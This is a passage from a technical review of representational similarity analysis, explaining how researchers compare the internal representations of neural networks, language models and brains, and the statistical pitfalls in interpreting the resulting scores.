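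Comparisons between networks need a different correction, because even untrained networks can resemble each other by preserving the distances between inputs. *Convergent representations of elastic-wave structure emerge across deliberately distinct seismic training routes* (2026) uses "learning-delta" RSA on networks trained on seismic recordings. It averages the RDMs of five randomly initialized copies of a network, subtracts that average from the trained network's RDM, and correlates the differences across networks. This could work poorly if the random copies' distances are all similar, because subtracting nearly the same value from every distance barely changes the correlation.

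### Turning scores into a map

Multidimensional scaling turns a matrix of scores into a map with one point per layer or network. It places the points so that the distances between them match the dissimilarities as closely as possible.

Marvin Theiss's tutorial *Representational similarity analysis* compares the next-to-last layers of four image classifiers, using 100 images. AlexNet and VGG11 (4,096 units each) had a Spearman correlation of 0.74, and ResNet-50 (2,048 units) and the transformer ViT-B/16 (768 units) had one of 0.65. The other four pairs scored between 0.23 and 0.39. The networks therefore form two clusters, with ResNet-50 closer to the transformer than to the other two convolutional networks.

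The tutorial uses 1 minus the score as the dissimilarity, which is simple but can make the direct distance between two layers longer than the route through a third. Suppose layers 1 and 2 score 0.707, layers 2 and 3 score 0.707, and layers 1 and 3 score 0. The direct distance from layer 1 to layer 3 is 1, but the route through layer 2 is 0.59. Using the angle whose cosine is the score fixes this, because the distances become 45°, 45° and 90°. The angle works for Spearman and Pearson scores as well as for CKA, since each is the cosine of an angle between two lists of numbers.

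Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, used the CKA version of this angle to represent image classifiers as paths, with a point for each layer, one for the raw pixels and one for the correct labels. They measured the length of each layer's step, the turns between steps, and the progress toward the labels. Wide and deep networks differed in the size and direction of their steps.

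Plotting many layers in two dimensions distorts some of the distances between them. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) found that multidimensional scaling straight to two dimensions gave a qualitatively different result from scaling to more dimensions first. Lange and colleagues scaled to 15 dimensions and then plotted the two main directions. The original distance matrix is still worth publishing next to the plot.

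In transformers, the running sum also affects the map. Under the i/j baseline, the step from layer 1 to layer 2 is 60°, while the step from layer 31 to layer 32 is 14°. The early layers would therefore appear to change the representation most, even if every layer added an equally large update.

### Networks trained from different random starts

RSA can also show at what depth retrained copies of a network diverge. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier that differed only in their initial random weights. All ten were between 84.4% and 85.9% accurate. They built an RDM for each layer from 1,000 images, 100 in each of ten categories, using correlation distance. For all 45 pairs of copies, they computed the squared Pearson correlation between the RDMs, which they call consistency.

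The copies were very similar in the first layer, but consistency fell to 44% in the last one. Consistency is a squared value, so 44% corresponds to an ordinary RSA score of about 0.66. Changing only the random start lowered consistency about as much as also training the copies on completely different images of the same categories.

The decline also appeared in two other designs. In one, consistency fell to 71%. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports that consistency in AlexNet was above 95% at the third layer. It then fell to 62% at the sixth layer and recovered to 84% at the next-to-last.

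Mehrer and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to how the networks arranged images within categories. When they averaged the activations for each category and compared only the ten averages, consistency in the nine-layer network's last layer was 88%. They argue that training for classification requires the categories to be separable but hardly constrains where each image goes within its category.

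Consistency also depended on the choice of distance. In the same layer, it was 74% with Euclidean distance instead of 44%. Consistency declined with depth for every distance tested, but the size of the decline depended as much on the distance as on the networks.

Later results partly agree. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) used CKA to compare copies of ResNet-18 trained on different spatial tasks, such as estimating an object's position. In the early and middle layers, most networks trained on different tasks were almost as similar to each other as networks trained on the same task from different random initializations. Their representations grouped by task only in the last few layers.

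However, agreement doesn't always fall with depth. Wolfram and Schein found that the middle and late layers of different language models matched as well as the early ones did. They used a different measure and models with different designs, so the two results don't directly conflict. Predicting the next word may also constrain late layers more than choosing one of ten categories does.

### Testing a hypothesis about a layer

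Researchers can also correlate every layer's RDM with a hypothesis matrix, like the earlier one for animals and vehicles. Using a matrix with 0 for pairs in the same category and 1 for pairs in different categories shows which layers' distances depend most on category. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) similarly uses RSA to test whether networks trained by reinforcement learning encode particular symmetries of their task.

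These scores can look low even when the hypothesis is exactly right. Let p be the fraction of pairs that share a category, and suppose a layer places all of those pairs closer together than any other pair. With the ranks rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

1. The average ranks of the two groups of pairs differ by ½.
2. The standard deviation is 1/√12 for the ranks and √(p(1 − p)) for the hypothesis.
3. Spearman's correlation is therefore ½ × √(p(1 − p)) × √12 = √(3p(1 − p)).

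For 1,000 images in ten equal categories, p is about 0.10, and the highest possible score is 0.52 with Spearman and 0.27, the square of that, with rho-a. A score of 0.45 would therefore mean nearly perfect separation with Spearman but would be impossible with rho-a. The maximum depends only on p, so comparing layers on the same stimuli is still fair.

### Following a network through training

Researchers can also compute these scores at intervals during training, as *Structure Before Collapse* did for small transformers trained on invented languages. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs described a color and a shape, such as a small dark red circle, and the model had to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels did not indicate that "red circle" and "red square" have anything in common.

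The study compared the similarities in the model's last layer with two hypothesis matrices:

- **The meaning matrix** counts the attributes that two inputs share. It contains 2 for two red circles, 1 for a red circle and a red square, and 0 for a red circle and a blue square.
- **The label matrix** contains 1 if two inputs have the same label and 0 otherwise. This is the pattern predicted by the theory of neural collapse, according to which long training on such a task pulls inputs with the same label together and makes different labels equally far apart.

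The match with the meaning matrix rose early, to nearly 1 in some models, and then declined. The match with the label matrix kept rising for most of the 10,000 passes through the data. The largest models showed both effects most strongly, so the early grouping by meaning wasn't due to limited model capacity.

The pattern was similar in two more complicated languages, one with a simple sentence template and one with nested phrases. In the nested language, though, the narrowest models kept more of their match with meaning. All the models were tiny and saw the same examples thousands of times, whereas large language models see most of their data only once or a few times, so the late decline may not occur in them.

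Training can also make the representations in copies of a network less similar. In Mehrer and colleagues' nine-layer classifier, consistency between copies was highest after the first pass through the data and fell as accuracy rose (correlation −0.91).

### Separating overlapping hypotheses

The meaning and label matrices overlap, because two inputs with the same label also share both attributes. With two colors and four shapes in equal numbers, half of all pairs share a color, a quarter share a shape and an eighth share both. The two matrices therefore correlate at 5/7, or 0.71. A network whose similarity matrix matched the label matrix exactly would still score 0.71 with the meaning matrix.

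Partial correlation removes this overlap. If r₁ and r₂ are the network's correlations with the two hypotheses, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the hypotheses, then the correlation with the first hypothesis, controlling for the second, is

(r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / √[(1 − r₂²)(1 − r₁₂²)]

This is the correlation that remains after subtracting from both the network's matrix and the first hypothesis whatever a straight-line fit to the second hypothesis can predict. For Spearman, the same formula works with rank correlations. Here are made-up scores for two stages of training:

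| Stage | Meaning | Label | Meaning, controlling for label | Label, controlling for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Late | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

Almost all of the late score of 0.65 with meaning comes from the overlap with the label matrix. The same is true of the early score of 0.70 with the label.

*Structure Before Collapse* used a simpler check, removing all pairs with the same label and recomputing the match between representations and meaning on the rest. The label matrix is constant across the remaining pairs, so it can't explain any differences among them. The match still rose early and fell later, which supports the claim that the models had grouped different labels by shared attributes. This check works well when one hypothesis has only two values, but partial correlation or regression is more practical when both hypotheses are graded.

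Schiekiera and colleagues used regression in their word-association study, where the hypothesis matrices came from the models' own answers. In the list task, a model received a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. This was repeated 313 times per noun so that every other noun in the 5,000-word vocabulary appeared once. In the free association task, a model named five words related to a noun, 126 times per noun. The eight models completed more than 17.5 million trials in total.

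The layer that best matched the list answers depended on how the researchers presented the words. When they took each noun's vector from a prompt that asked for its meaning or from one of the task prompts, the match peaked about 30% of the way through the network on average. When they averaged the noun's vectors over 50 ordinary sentences, the peak moved to about 72%. The same model can therefore seem to represent word meaning early or late, so anyone describing a model's "semantic layers" needs to specify the prompt.

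Averaged over layers and prompts, a model's internal similarities correlated at 0.74 with the average of the other seven models' internal similarities, compared with 0.43 for its own list answers. To check whether the answers improved predictions of the internal similarities, Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a regression on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. The other models' similarities, together with those from two older language models, explained 56.9% of the variance, and adding both kinds of answers raised this to 58.7%. Most of the information the answers gave about a model's internal similarities was therefore already available from the other predictors. The gain was much larger in some cases, such as 15.9 percentage points for Gemma-2-9b with vectors averaged over sentences.

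## What comparisons between language models have found

Schiekiera and colleagues could predict a model's internal similarities better from other models than from its own answers, so language models must have a lot in common. Wu and Khosla tried to find out what the models share by changing which pairs of sentences count towards the RSA score, and then changing the sentences themselves.

Wu and Khosla compared 16 models that are small by current standards. Eight are encoders such as BERT, which read a whole text at once. Two are versions of GPT-2, and the other six are Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with between half a billion and seven billion parameters. Wu and Khosla averaged each model's next-to-last layer over tokens, subtracted each unit's mean, and computed correlation distances. On web text, the Spearman correlation between two models averaged about 0.53.

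### Giving nearby pairs more weight

Wu and Khosla took 10,000 sentences from each of two collections of web text, which gives 50 million pairs per collection. Nearly all of these pairs are unrelated sentences, and they largely determine the 0.53. Neighborhood-weighted RSA (NW-RSA) gives more weight to pairs that are close together:

NW-RSA = Σ W(u − ū)(v − v̄) / √[Σ W(u − ū)² × Σ W(v − v̄)²]

The sums run over all pairs of stimuli. For each pair, u and v are its ranks in the two networks' RDMs, and W is its weight. ū and v̄ are the weighted averages of u and v. The ranks come from the full set of pairs, whatever the weights. If all the weights are equal, the formula gives Spearman's correlation.

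Wu and Khosla use two kinds of weights:

- **Binary weights** are 1 if either stimulus is among the other's k nearest neighbors in either network, and 0 otherwise.
- **Graded weights** are exp(−(Dᴬ + Dᴮ)/2τ), where Dᴬ and Dᴮ are the pair's distances in the two networks. A smaller τ puts more of the weight on close pairs.

Here are the scores with binary weights for models A and B from the four-stimulus example:

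| k | Pairs that count | NW-RSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 6 (all) | 0.94 |

With k = 1, only cat–dog and car–truck count, and the two models rank those pairs in opposite orders. Their mutual-nearest-neighbor score is still 1.00, because each stimulus has the same nearest neighbor in both models. NW-RSA instead measures whether two networks rank the close pairs in the same order.

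The local score, NW-RSA, can be higher or lower than ordinary RSA. Wu and Khosla simulated 20 points in five classes. When two networks had the same arrangement within each class but put the classes in different places, NW-RSA was 1.00 for k up to 3 and ordinary RSA was 0.14. When the classes stayed in place but the points within each class swapped positions, NW-RSA was −0.16 at k = 1 and ordinary RSA was 0.93.

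The language models behaved more like the second case:

| Neighbors per sentence | Share of the 10,000 sentences | Average NW-RSA |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 0.31 |
| All | 100% | 0.53 |

Graded weights gave the same pattern, and the score was close to the global score when τ was about 0.1. Wu and Khosla conclude that the models arrange sentences similarly at a coarse scale but differ substantially within local neighborhoods.

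### How low is 0.10?

With binary weights, the expected score for two unrelated networks isn't zero, even when k is small. A score of 0.10 looks like almost no agreement, and it should be compared with that chance level.

1. Hardly any pair is close in both networks, so about half of the pairs that count are close in A and the other half are close in B.
2. Rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. A pair that is close in A has a rank near 0 in A and could have any rank in B. The reverse is true for a pair that is close in B.
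3. In each network, the ranks therefore average 1/4 and their squares average 1/6, so the variance is 1/6 − 1/16 = 5/48.
4. One of the two ranks is always near 0, so their product is too. The covariance is 0 − 1/16.
5. The correlation is −(1/16) / (5/48) = −0.6.

This assumes that every sentence's neighbors are about equally close. In real data, some sentences are more isolated than others, which should bring the baseline nearer to zero. Even so, 0.10 may be well above chance. A permutation test for NW-RSA has to recompute the weights after every shuffle, or it will not account for this effect.

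Graded weights don't have this problem because each weight is a factor from A multiplied by a factor from B. Weighting two unrelated networks therefore leaves them unrelated, and the baseline is about zero, so the graded result is better evidence of a real drop.

The score would probably drop somewhat when only close pairs are compared, even if two networks matched equally well at every distance, because close pairs differ little in rank and a little noise can reorder them. For example, if two networks' distances were jointly Gaussian with a Spearman correlation of 0.53, the correlation over only the pairs among the closest 0.5% in either network would be negative. The local scores are therefore good evidence that models often rank close pairs differently, but weaker evidence that models match less well on fine distinctions than on broad ones.

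### Agreement among sentences of one kind

A second experiment by Wu and Khosla avoids the selection problem because it groups sentences by their linguistic properties instead of their distances. They had one language model write the sentences and another check them. Each of five properties had 150 "anchor" sentences, and each anchor had 50 other sentences that shared that property. They computed ordinary RSA within each group of 50 and averaged the results.

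| What the 50 sentences share | Average RSA |
|---|---|
| The underlying task or correct answer | 0.52 |
| Meaning | 0.50 |
| The context they belong to | 0.46 |
| The relations described, but not who or what is involved | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form | 0.33 |
| Nothing in particular (the 150 anchors) | 0.48 |

The score for 50 paraphrases of one sentence was slightly higher than the score for 150 unrelated sentences. If models agreed only on broad differences such as topic, the paraphrase score should have been much lower, so the result suggests that models share some fairly fine distinctions. This doesn't contradict the NW-RSA result, because paraphrases aren't necessarily each other's nearest neighbors.

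Those distinctions may reflect form more than meaning. For the paraphrases, which differ in wording, sentence structure and style, agreement between the models' arrangements is 0.50. It drops to 0.33 when the grammatical form is fixed and the content words vary.

### Changing what one model reads

Counterfactual RSA (CF-RSA) tests whether a particular property of the sentences contributes to the agreement. Network A reads the original sentences. Network B reads both the originals and altered versions of them, and the score is

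CF-RSA(A, B) = ρₛ(Dᴬᵢⱼ, δ(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)), taken over all i ≠ j

Here Dᴬᵢⱼ is the distance in A between sentences i and j, xᵢ is B's vector for the original sentence i, and x′ⱼ is B's vector for the altered sentence j. If the alteration doesn't change B's vectors, CF-RSA equals ordinary RSA. A drop means the alteration moved B's vectors enough to reorder the distances.

Wu and Khosla tried four kinds of change, with 750 pairs of sentences for each:

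| What changes | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Logical scope | In "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel", "Nobody" becomes "A person" | Falls from 0.43 to 0.18 |
| Event roles | In "The president advised the doctor", the two people trade places | Almost none |
| Discourse structure | "The boy kicked the ball" moves from before "The ball rolled away" to after it | Almost none |
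| Hierarchical syntax | "which athlete the team had recruited" becomes "which team the athlete had joined" | Almost none |

They repeated the test with two kinds of map, Procrustes and linear regression. They fitted each map on the original sentences and didn't refit it for the altered ones. Logical scope again stood out.

Wu and Khosla interpret the results to mean that agreement on the first set of sentences depends partly on logical meaning, while agreement on the other three depends largely on shared words. Swapping the president and the doctor leaves the same words in the sentence, and averaging over tokens hides much of the effect of changing their order. Replacing "Nobody" with "A person" changes the words as well as the logic, but they point out that the effect of logical scope grows through the middle layers, which suggests that different words aren't the whole explanation. They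 also acknowledge that an alteration can change several properties at once, so the test doesn't identify a unique cause.

The size of the drop also depends on whether the property separates the original sentences. Suppose both networks place two positive sentences at 0 and 1 on a line, and two negated ones at 10 and 11. Their RSA score is 1. Reversing each sentence's polarity moves the sentences at 0 and 1 to 10 and 11, and those at 10 and 11 to 0 and 1. CF-RSA falls to −0.73 because each altered sentence is now in the opposite group. If a role swap moved every sentence by only 0.1, the score would hardly change, even if both networks encoded every swap.

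The near-zero effects for roles, syntax and discourse show only that altering these properties shifts a sentence's representation by a small amount compared with the distances between different sentences. The models may still encode the properties. The distance from each sentence to its own altered version would measure the shift directly, but CF-RSA leaves out these distances because they are on the diagonal, so it would help to report their average next to the score.

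### Paraphrases, scrambled sentences and nonsense

With another 750 sentences, Wu and Khosla compared rewording with scrambling. One model always read the original sentences.

| What the other model read | RSA |
|---|---|
| The original sentences | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases | 0.44 |
| The same words in random order | 0.22 |
| Only the content words, in random order | 0.21 |

Paraphrasing a sentence lowers the score much less than scrambling its words does, even though a paraphrase may share few words with the original. So agreement between models can't depend only on which words are present. The tiny effect of swapping two people is consistent with this, because the swap leaves a normal sentence with nearly the same structure, while scrambling destroys that structure.

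In another experiment, both models read the same sentences from public data sets, in which a program called Wuggy had replaced words with pseudowords of similar length and spelling.

| What both models read | Real content words | Sentence structure | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with one word replaced | Mostly | Yes | About 0.48 |
| Word lists | Yes | No | 0.38 |
| Pseudoword sentences ("jabberwocky") | No | Yes | 0.34 |
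| Nonword lists | No | No | 0.31 |

Agreement was highest for intact sentences, though replacing one word made little difference. Agreement for word lists was 0.38, compared with 0.21 in the previous experiment, because both models were now given the lists. The previous experiment compared a list in one model with a full sentence in the other.

The score of 0.31 for nonword lists is probably the study's most important result for interpreting RSA scores. Two models can agree to that extent about text with no meaning or grammar, so a score of 0.3 on its own is little evidence that they share an understanding of language. Both models might be responding to the length of the lists or to spelling patterns, which the experiment doesn't separate. Length and spelling may matter less when the text makes sense, so subtracting 0.31 from a score for real sentences isn't a reliable way to measure agreement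 about meaning.

### From the first layer to the last

Wu and Khosla repeated these experiments at different depths, pairing layers by their relative position in each model. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals nearly as well as the originals matched each other, and better than paraphrases did. Within the early layers, paraphrases began to match the originals better than scrambled sentences did, and the gap grew through the middle of the network. The first layer seems to reflect mainly which words are present, while later layers seem to depend more on how those words are combined.

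Logical scope had the largest of the four effects at every depth. This effect was smallest in the first layer, grew through the middle layers and shrank again towards the output. Event roles had a negligible effect throughout. Among the groups of similar sentences, those with the same grammatical form had the lowest agreement at every depth.

Intact sentences scored higher than word lists and nonsense at every depth, and their advantage was larger in later layers than in the first. Results were similar for a second set of stimuli, written by people for an earlier brain study, except that nonword lists scored at least as high as sentences in the earliest layers.

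Overall agreement between models declined with depth for both the anchors and the groups of similar sentences. The main results come from the next-to-last layer, so they may understate how similar the models' middle layers are.

### Does agreement grow with capability?

Gröger and colleagues found that more capable language models share more neighbors with image models, but after correction for chance, they found little evidence of a similar rise in global agreement. This may seem to contradict Wu and Khosla, whose models agreed more globally than locally. The two findings are compatible because they answer different questions, as some made-up scores show:

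| Models compared | Local score | Global score |
|---|---|---|
| Two weaker models | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Two stronger models | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Wu and Khosla compare the global and local scores within each row, and the global score is higher in both rows. Gröger and colleagues instead look at how each score changes down its column, where only the local score increases.

The two studies also define local agreement differently, and two models can share many neighbors but rank them differently. In Schiekiera and colleagues' study of 5,000 nouns, a model shared an average of 51% of each noun's five nearest neighbors with the average of the other seven models, compared with 0.1% expected by chance.

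It is still unclear whether global agreement grows with capability. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the way researchers calibrate the best score over all pairs of layers can make the trend in CKA disappear. For the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. With the layer fixed in advance, at either the middle or the end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign.

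RSA on activations also provides evidence for a global trend. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted 67 open language models with a few worked examples, then a description of an everyday object for the model to name. They built an RDM for each model from its activations for the descriptions, then compared the RDMs.

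Models that named more than 70% of the objects correctly had similar RDMs, while the RDMs of models below 50% differed from those and from one another. Models whose RDMs more closely matched that of LLaMA3-70B, one of the strongest models in the study, tended to do better at naming objects (ρ = 0.87) and on a range of other language and reasoning tests (ρ = 0.83).

This doesn't refute Gröger and colleagues, who compared language models with image models. It may also have a simpler explanation than convergence on a shared view of the world. A model that can't identify the object a description refers to won't reliably place that description near those of similar objects, so its RDM will differ from a good model's. The correlation with other tests makes this less likely to be the full explanation, but a model that is good at one language task tends to be good at others.

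### Comparing language models with people

Xu and colleagues also used activations to compare LLaMA3-70B with people. On SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the similarities computed from the model's activations had a Spearman correlation of 0.776 with the ratings. FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, reached 0.464.

The model did less well at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. It was right 52.4% of the time, just over halfway between chance (33.3%) and the noise ceiling (67.7%). Its predictions were worst when people seemed to choose by color or texture. People had seen pictures of the objects, while the model was given only written descriptions.

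Companies often don't release their models' activations, so other studies build the RDMs from ratings. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, had language models rate the similarity of every pair of 67 words, which makes 2,211 pairs. They ran each model 24 times under different invented names, averaged the ratings, and compared the result with the average ratings of eight people. The words covered people, animals, natural objects and man-made objects. These are some of the Spearman correlations:

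| Model | All pairs | Same category | Different categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.776 | 0.859 | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.765 | 0.856 | 0.608 |
| Llama-4 | 0.712 | 0.787 | 0.548 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.706 | 0.814 | 0.498 |
| GloVe | 0.643 | 0.801 | 0.485 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.456 | 0.472 | 0.293 |

Newer and larger models usually agreed more with people, but the full-size GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5-mini. The study also tested GloVe, another older method that gives each word one fixed vector, using the vectors directly instead of ratings. GloVe scored much higher than GPT-3.5 and came close to the newest models for words in the same category, so a high score on this task doesn't require a sophisticated model.

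Agreement was higher within categories than between them. This may not contradict Wu and Khosla's result, though it looks like the opposite, because the better models rated most pairs from different categories near zero, and correlations tend to be low when ratings vary so little. The categories are also broad. "Cow" and "goat" are both animals, but so are many pairs that are far less alike, and Ogg and colleagues didn't select pairs by their distance.

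The match also depended on whether the models received words or pictures of the objects. When GPT-5-mini rated words, its similarities correlated at 0.749 with human similarities based on pictures. When it rated pictures, the correlation was 0.619 or 0.690, depending on the set of pictures. One model can therefore have several RDMs for the same objects.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, also used ratings, but built their matrices in another way. They had 211 students and several models answer 40 questions about each of 240 sentences, such as whether it was sarcastic, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each sentence's 40 ratings form a vector, and the RDM contains the Euclidean distances between these vectors. Two versions of the prompt gave these correlations with the students' RDM:

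| Model | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.49 | 0.19 |

The second prompt only added instructions to stay within the scale and to justify the rating in one sentence. These additions cut Llama's score by more than half, so a single prompt may not be enough to measure how closely a small model agrees with people.

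The models agreed with people more closely on the average ratings than on the distances between sentences. Bollepally and colleagues suggest that similar answers may come from different underlying representations. These RDMs can't show whether this is true, because they are computed from the same answers. Correlations between distances also tend to be lower than correlations between the values used to compute them.

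A comparison of three Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters found no consistent effect of size. Agreement on emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 from the smallest model to the largest, but the largest did best on sarcasm and slang. This is weak evidence about size because the models belong to different generations and each category had only 20 ordinary sentences, so few that scores can vary a lot by chance.

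*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* found that larger language models agreed more with people. Five models and 20 people rated 766 Mandarin words on ten properties, such as emotion and movement. The RDMs compare the ten properties, not the words, so each has only 45 distinct entries. GPT-3.5 agreed least with people. The models' estimated size ranking explained about 16% of the variance in agreement, though OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its four GPT models in the study.

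Ratings are an imperfect substitute for activations. In Schiekiera and colleagues' study, a model's answers matched its activations only moderately, and free association gave the weaker match. They attribute this to its open-ended answers, because different words shared few responses. Having the model choose from a fixed list avoided that problem. A study based on ratings can show whether a model judges similarity as people do, but its score shouldn't go in the same table as one based on activations.

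## What a high or low score shows

A high RSA score shows that two systems arrange stimuli alike, but researchers often want to claim that the systems also respond to the same features of the stimuli or compute the same thing. A high score supports a claim about shared features only if different features rarely produce similar distances. A low score counts against shared computation only if networks that compute the same thing must have similar distances. Neither assumption holds in general, and researchers have built networks that violate each one.

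### Different features, similar distances

Suppose one network responds only to a sentence's length and another only to how formal it is. If the stimuli are contracts and text messages, the long sentences are also the formal ones, so both networks separate the same pairs. The earlier proof about squared distances shows that if length and formality are jointly Gaussian with correlation r, the networks' squared distances correlate at r². Two networks with no feature in common would therefore score 0.81 when r = 0.9 and 0.25 when r = 0.5. A permutation test wouldn't reveal this, because the two RDMs really are related.

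*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this a "mimic effect". Its simplest demonstration used two simulated systems and 100 input points in two clusters. One system's similarities depended on the straight-line distance between two inputs, and the other's on the angle between them.

| Cluster centers | Straight-line distance | Cosine similarity | Match between the systems |
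|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 0.25 | High |
| (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 1.00 | Low |

Both systems separate clusters that lie in different directions from the origin, but only the system that uses straight-line distance separates clusters that lie in the same direction. The systems are the same in both rows, so the score depends on which stimuli the researcher chose.

They then produced the effect in real networks. They started with VGG-16, an image classifier, and the ten categories of CIFAR-10:

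1. They trained one copy on the ordinary images and measured the distances between the ten categories in its last convolutional layer.
2. They made new versions of the images by adding a single pixel whose position gave away the category. For example, every ship had its pixel in one place and every dog had it in another.
3. In one version, they chose the ten positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the ordinary network's category distances. In two others, the correlation was near zero or negative.
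4. They trained a further copy on each version and compared it with the ordinary network.

| Pixel positions compared with the ordinary network's distances | Accuracy with the pixel | Accuracy without it | RSA with the pixel | RSA without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positively correlated | Near perfect | Near chance | Near the ceiling | Low |
| Uncorrelated | Near perfect | Near chance | Much lower | Low |
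| Negatively correlated | Near perfect | Near chance | Much lower | Low |

The copies trained with the pixel had learned nothing useful about what ships or dogs look like. But with well-placed pixels, one of them matched the ordinary network about as closely as a second ordinary network would. Dujmović and colleagues computed these scores from five images per category, chosen because the network's activations for them were typical of the category. That probably made the match look cleaner than randomly chosen images would have.

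### Does this happen with brains and real stimuli?

A third experiment replaced the ordinary network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, a brain area that responds to objects. The monkeys had seen 3,200 images in eight categories. Dujmović and colleagues added a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels to each image and again arranged the patches to match the category distances, this time those in the recordings. A network that relied entirely on the patches matched the recordings as well as one trained on ordinary photographs. The main comparison used an 8 × 8 table of category distances, which has only 28 distinct entries, but the full set of images gave similar results.

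In both experiments, the researchers had fitted the pixel positions to the target result, and there is no reason to expect such a fit in nature. To address this objection, their fourth experiment used the 92 images from the 2008 comparison of humans and monkeys. The researchers placed the pixels by hand according to the obvious hierarchy of categories, for example by putting pixels for living things close together and doing the same with pixels for faces. Averaged over five such layouts, the network matched human brain scans as well as an ordinary network did. With randomly placed pixels, the match was significantly worse.

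This is the most worrying of the four results because many features of real images follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats resemble each other in color, texture and shape, and differ from ships in all three. A network that used only texture could therefore get a high similarity score with a brain that used only shape.

Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show that this explains any published match. The brain experiments were also artificial in one respect, because the networks saw the patches or pixels but the monkeys and people had seen the original pictures. An easy check would be to compare only pairs within a category, because a network that relies on one pixel per category would not be expected to arrange individual faces as the brain does.

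A simulation in *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) points to the same weakness. The RSA scores stayed flat as the simulation varied how similarly two artificial brain areas responded to the stimulus properties that a model captured, and how much both areas responded to properties that the model missed.

### Stimuli that separate the features

The most direct remedy is to choose stimuli in which the candidate features vary independently. For length and formality, that means including long text messages and short contract clauses. If the two features no longer correlate, the expected score between the two networks falls from 0.81 to zero. Wu and Khosla's counterfactual RSA has a similar purpose, since it is designed to change only one property of a sentence.

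This only works for features that the researcher has thought of. For the others, Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing on more varied stimulus sets, because a match that comes from a shared feature should persist when the accidental correlations change. They also recommend "controversial stimuli", inputs chosen because two models respond to them differently. These are the stimuli most likely to reveal that a match comes from accidental correlations, and a large random sample may contain very few of them.

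Tianyu Cui and colleagues proposed a statistical remedy in 2022. They use regression to predict each network's similarities from the similarities between the raw inputs, then compare the residuals. With linear regression, the correlation between the residuals is the partial correlation from the section on overlapping hypotheses. If two networks score 0.60 with each other and each scores 0.70 with the inputs, the adjusted score is (0.60 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.22, so most of the original match came from structure already in the inputs.

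The adjustment is useful for the wide random layers discussed earlier, whose resemblance comes from their inputs. But it would do little about the planted pixel, because one pixel barely changes the overall distance between two photographs, so the input similarities barely reflect it. Dujmović and colleagues argue more generally that regression may not be enough when the confound is unknown.

Regression can also remove too much. If two language models both represent sentence length because they use it, regressing out length removes a real similarity. An adjusted score therefore reflects only the similarity between networks that the chosen input measure doesn't predict, so it makes sense to report it next to the raw score. For language models, researchers also have to decide what counts as input similarity, since word overlap, length and spelling would each give a different adjustment.

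### The same features, different distances

A low score can be just as misleading. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on tasks where the required computations were known exactly. In the basic version, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and gave two answers. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining inputs were noise.

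Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to report two features of its input, one easy and one hard. The network learned to report both perfectly on new data, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in its next-to-last layer. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, while the network was still improving on the hard one. The gap arose partly because the network learned the easy feature first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed it without closing it. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a hard feature can be encoded in more ways. The gap disappeared when they trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every pattern of its four inputs.

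RSA depends on distances, and features with more variance contribute more to distances. A small calculation shows what follows. Suppose that every feature is 0 for half of the stimuli and 1 for the rest, that the features are independent, and that each has its own direction in the layer. The squared distance between two stimuli is then a sum over the features on which they differ, weighted by each feature's share of the variance. With many stimuli, the Pearson correlation between two networks' squared distances is

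Σaₖbₖ / √(Σaₖ² × Σbₖ²)

where aₖ and bₖ are feature k's shares of the variance in the two networks. Here are the scores with a network that gives 90% of its variance to easy feature E and 10% to hard feature H:

| Other network | Features in common | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% E, 10% another hard feature | E | 0.99 |
| 90% another easy feature, 10% H | H | 0.01 |
| 10% E, 90% H | E and H | 0.22 |

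The network that represents exactly the same two features scores 0.22, while one that lacks the hard feature scores 0.99. Uneven variance can therefore make scores misleadingly high or low.

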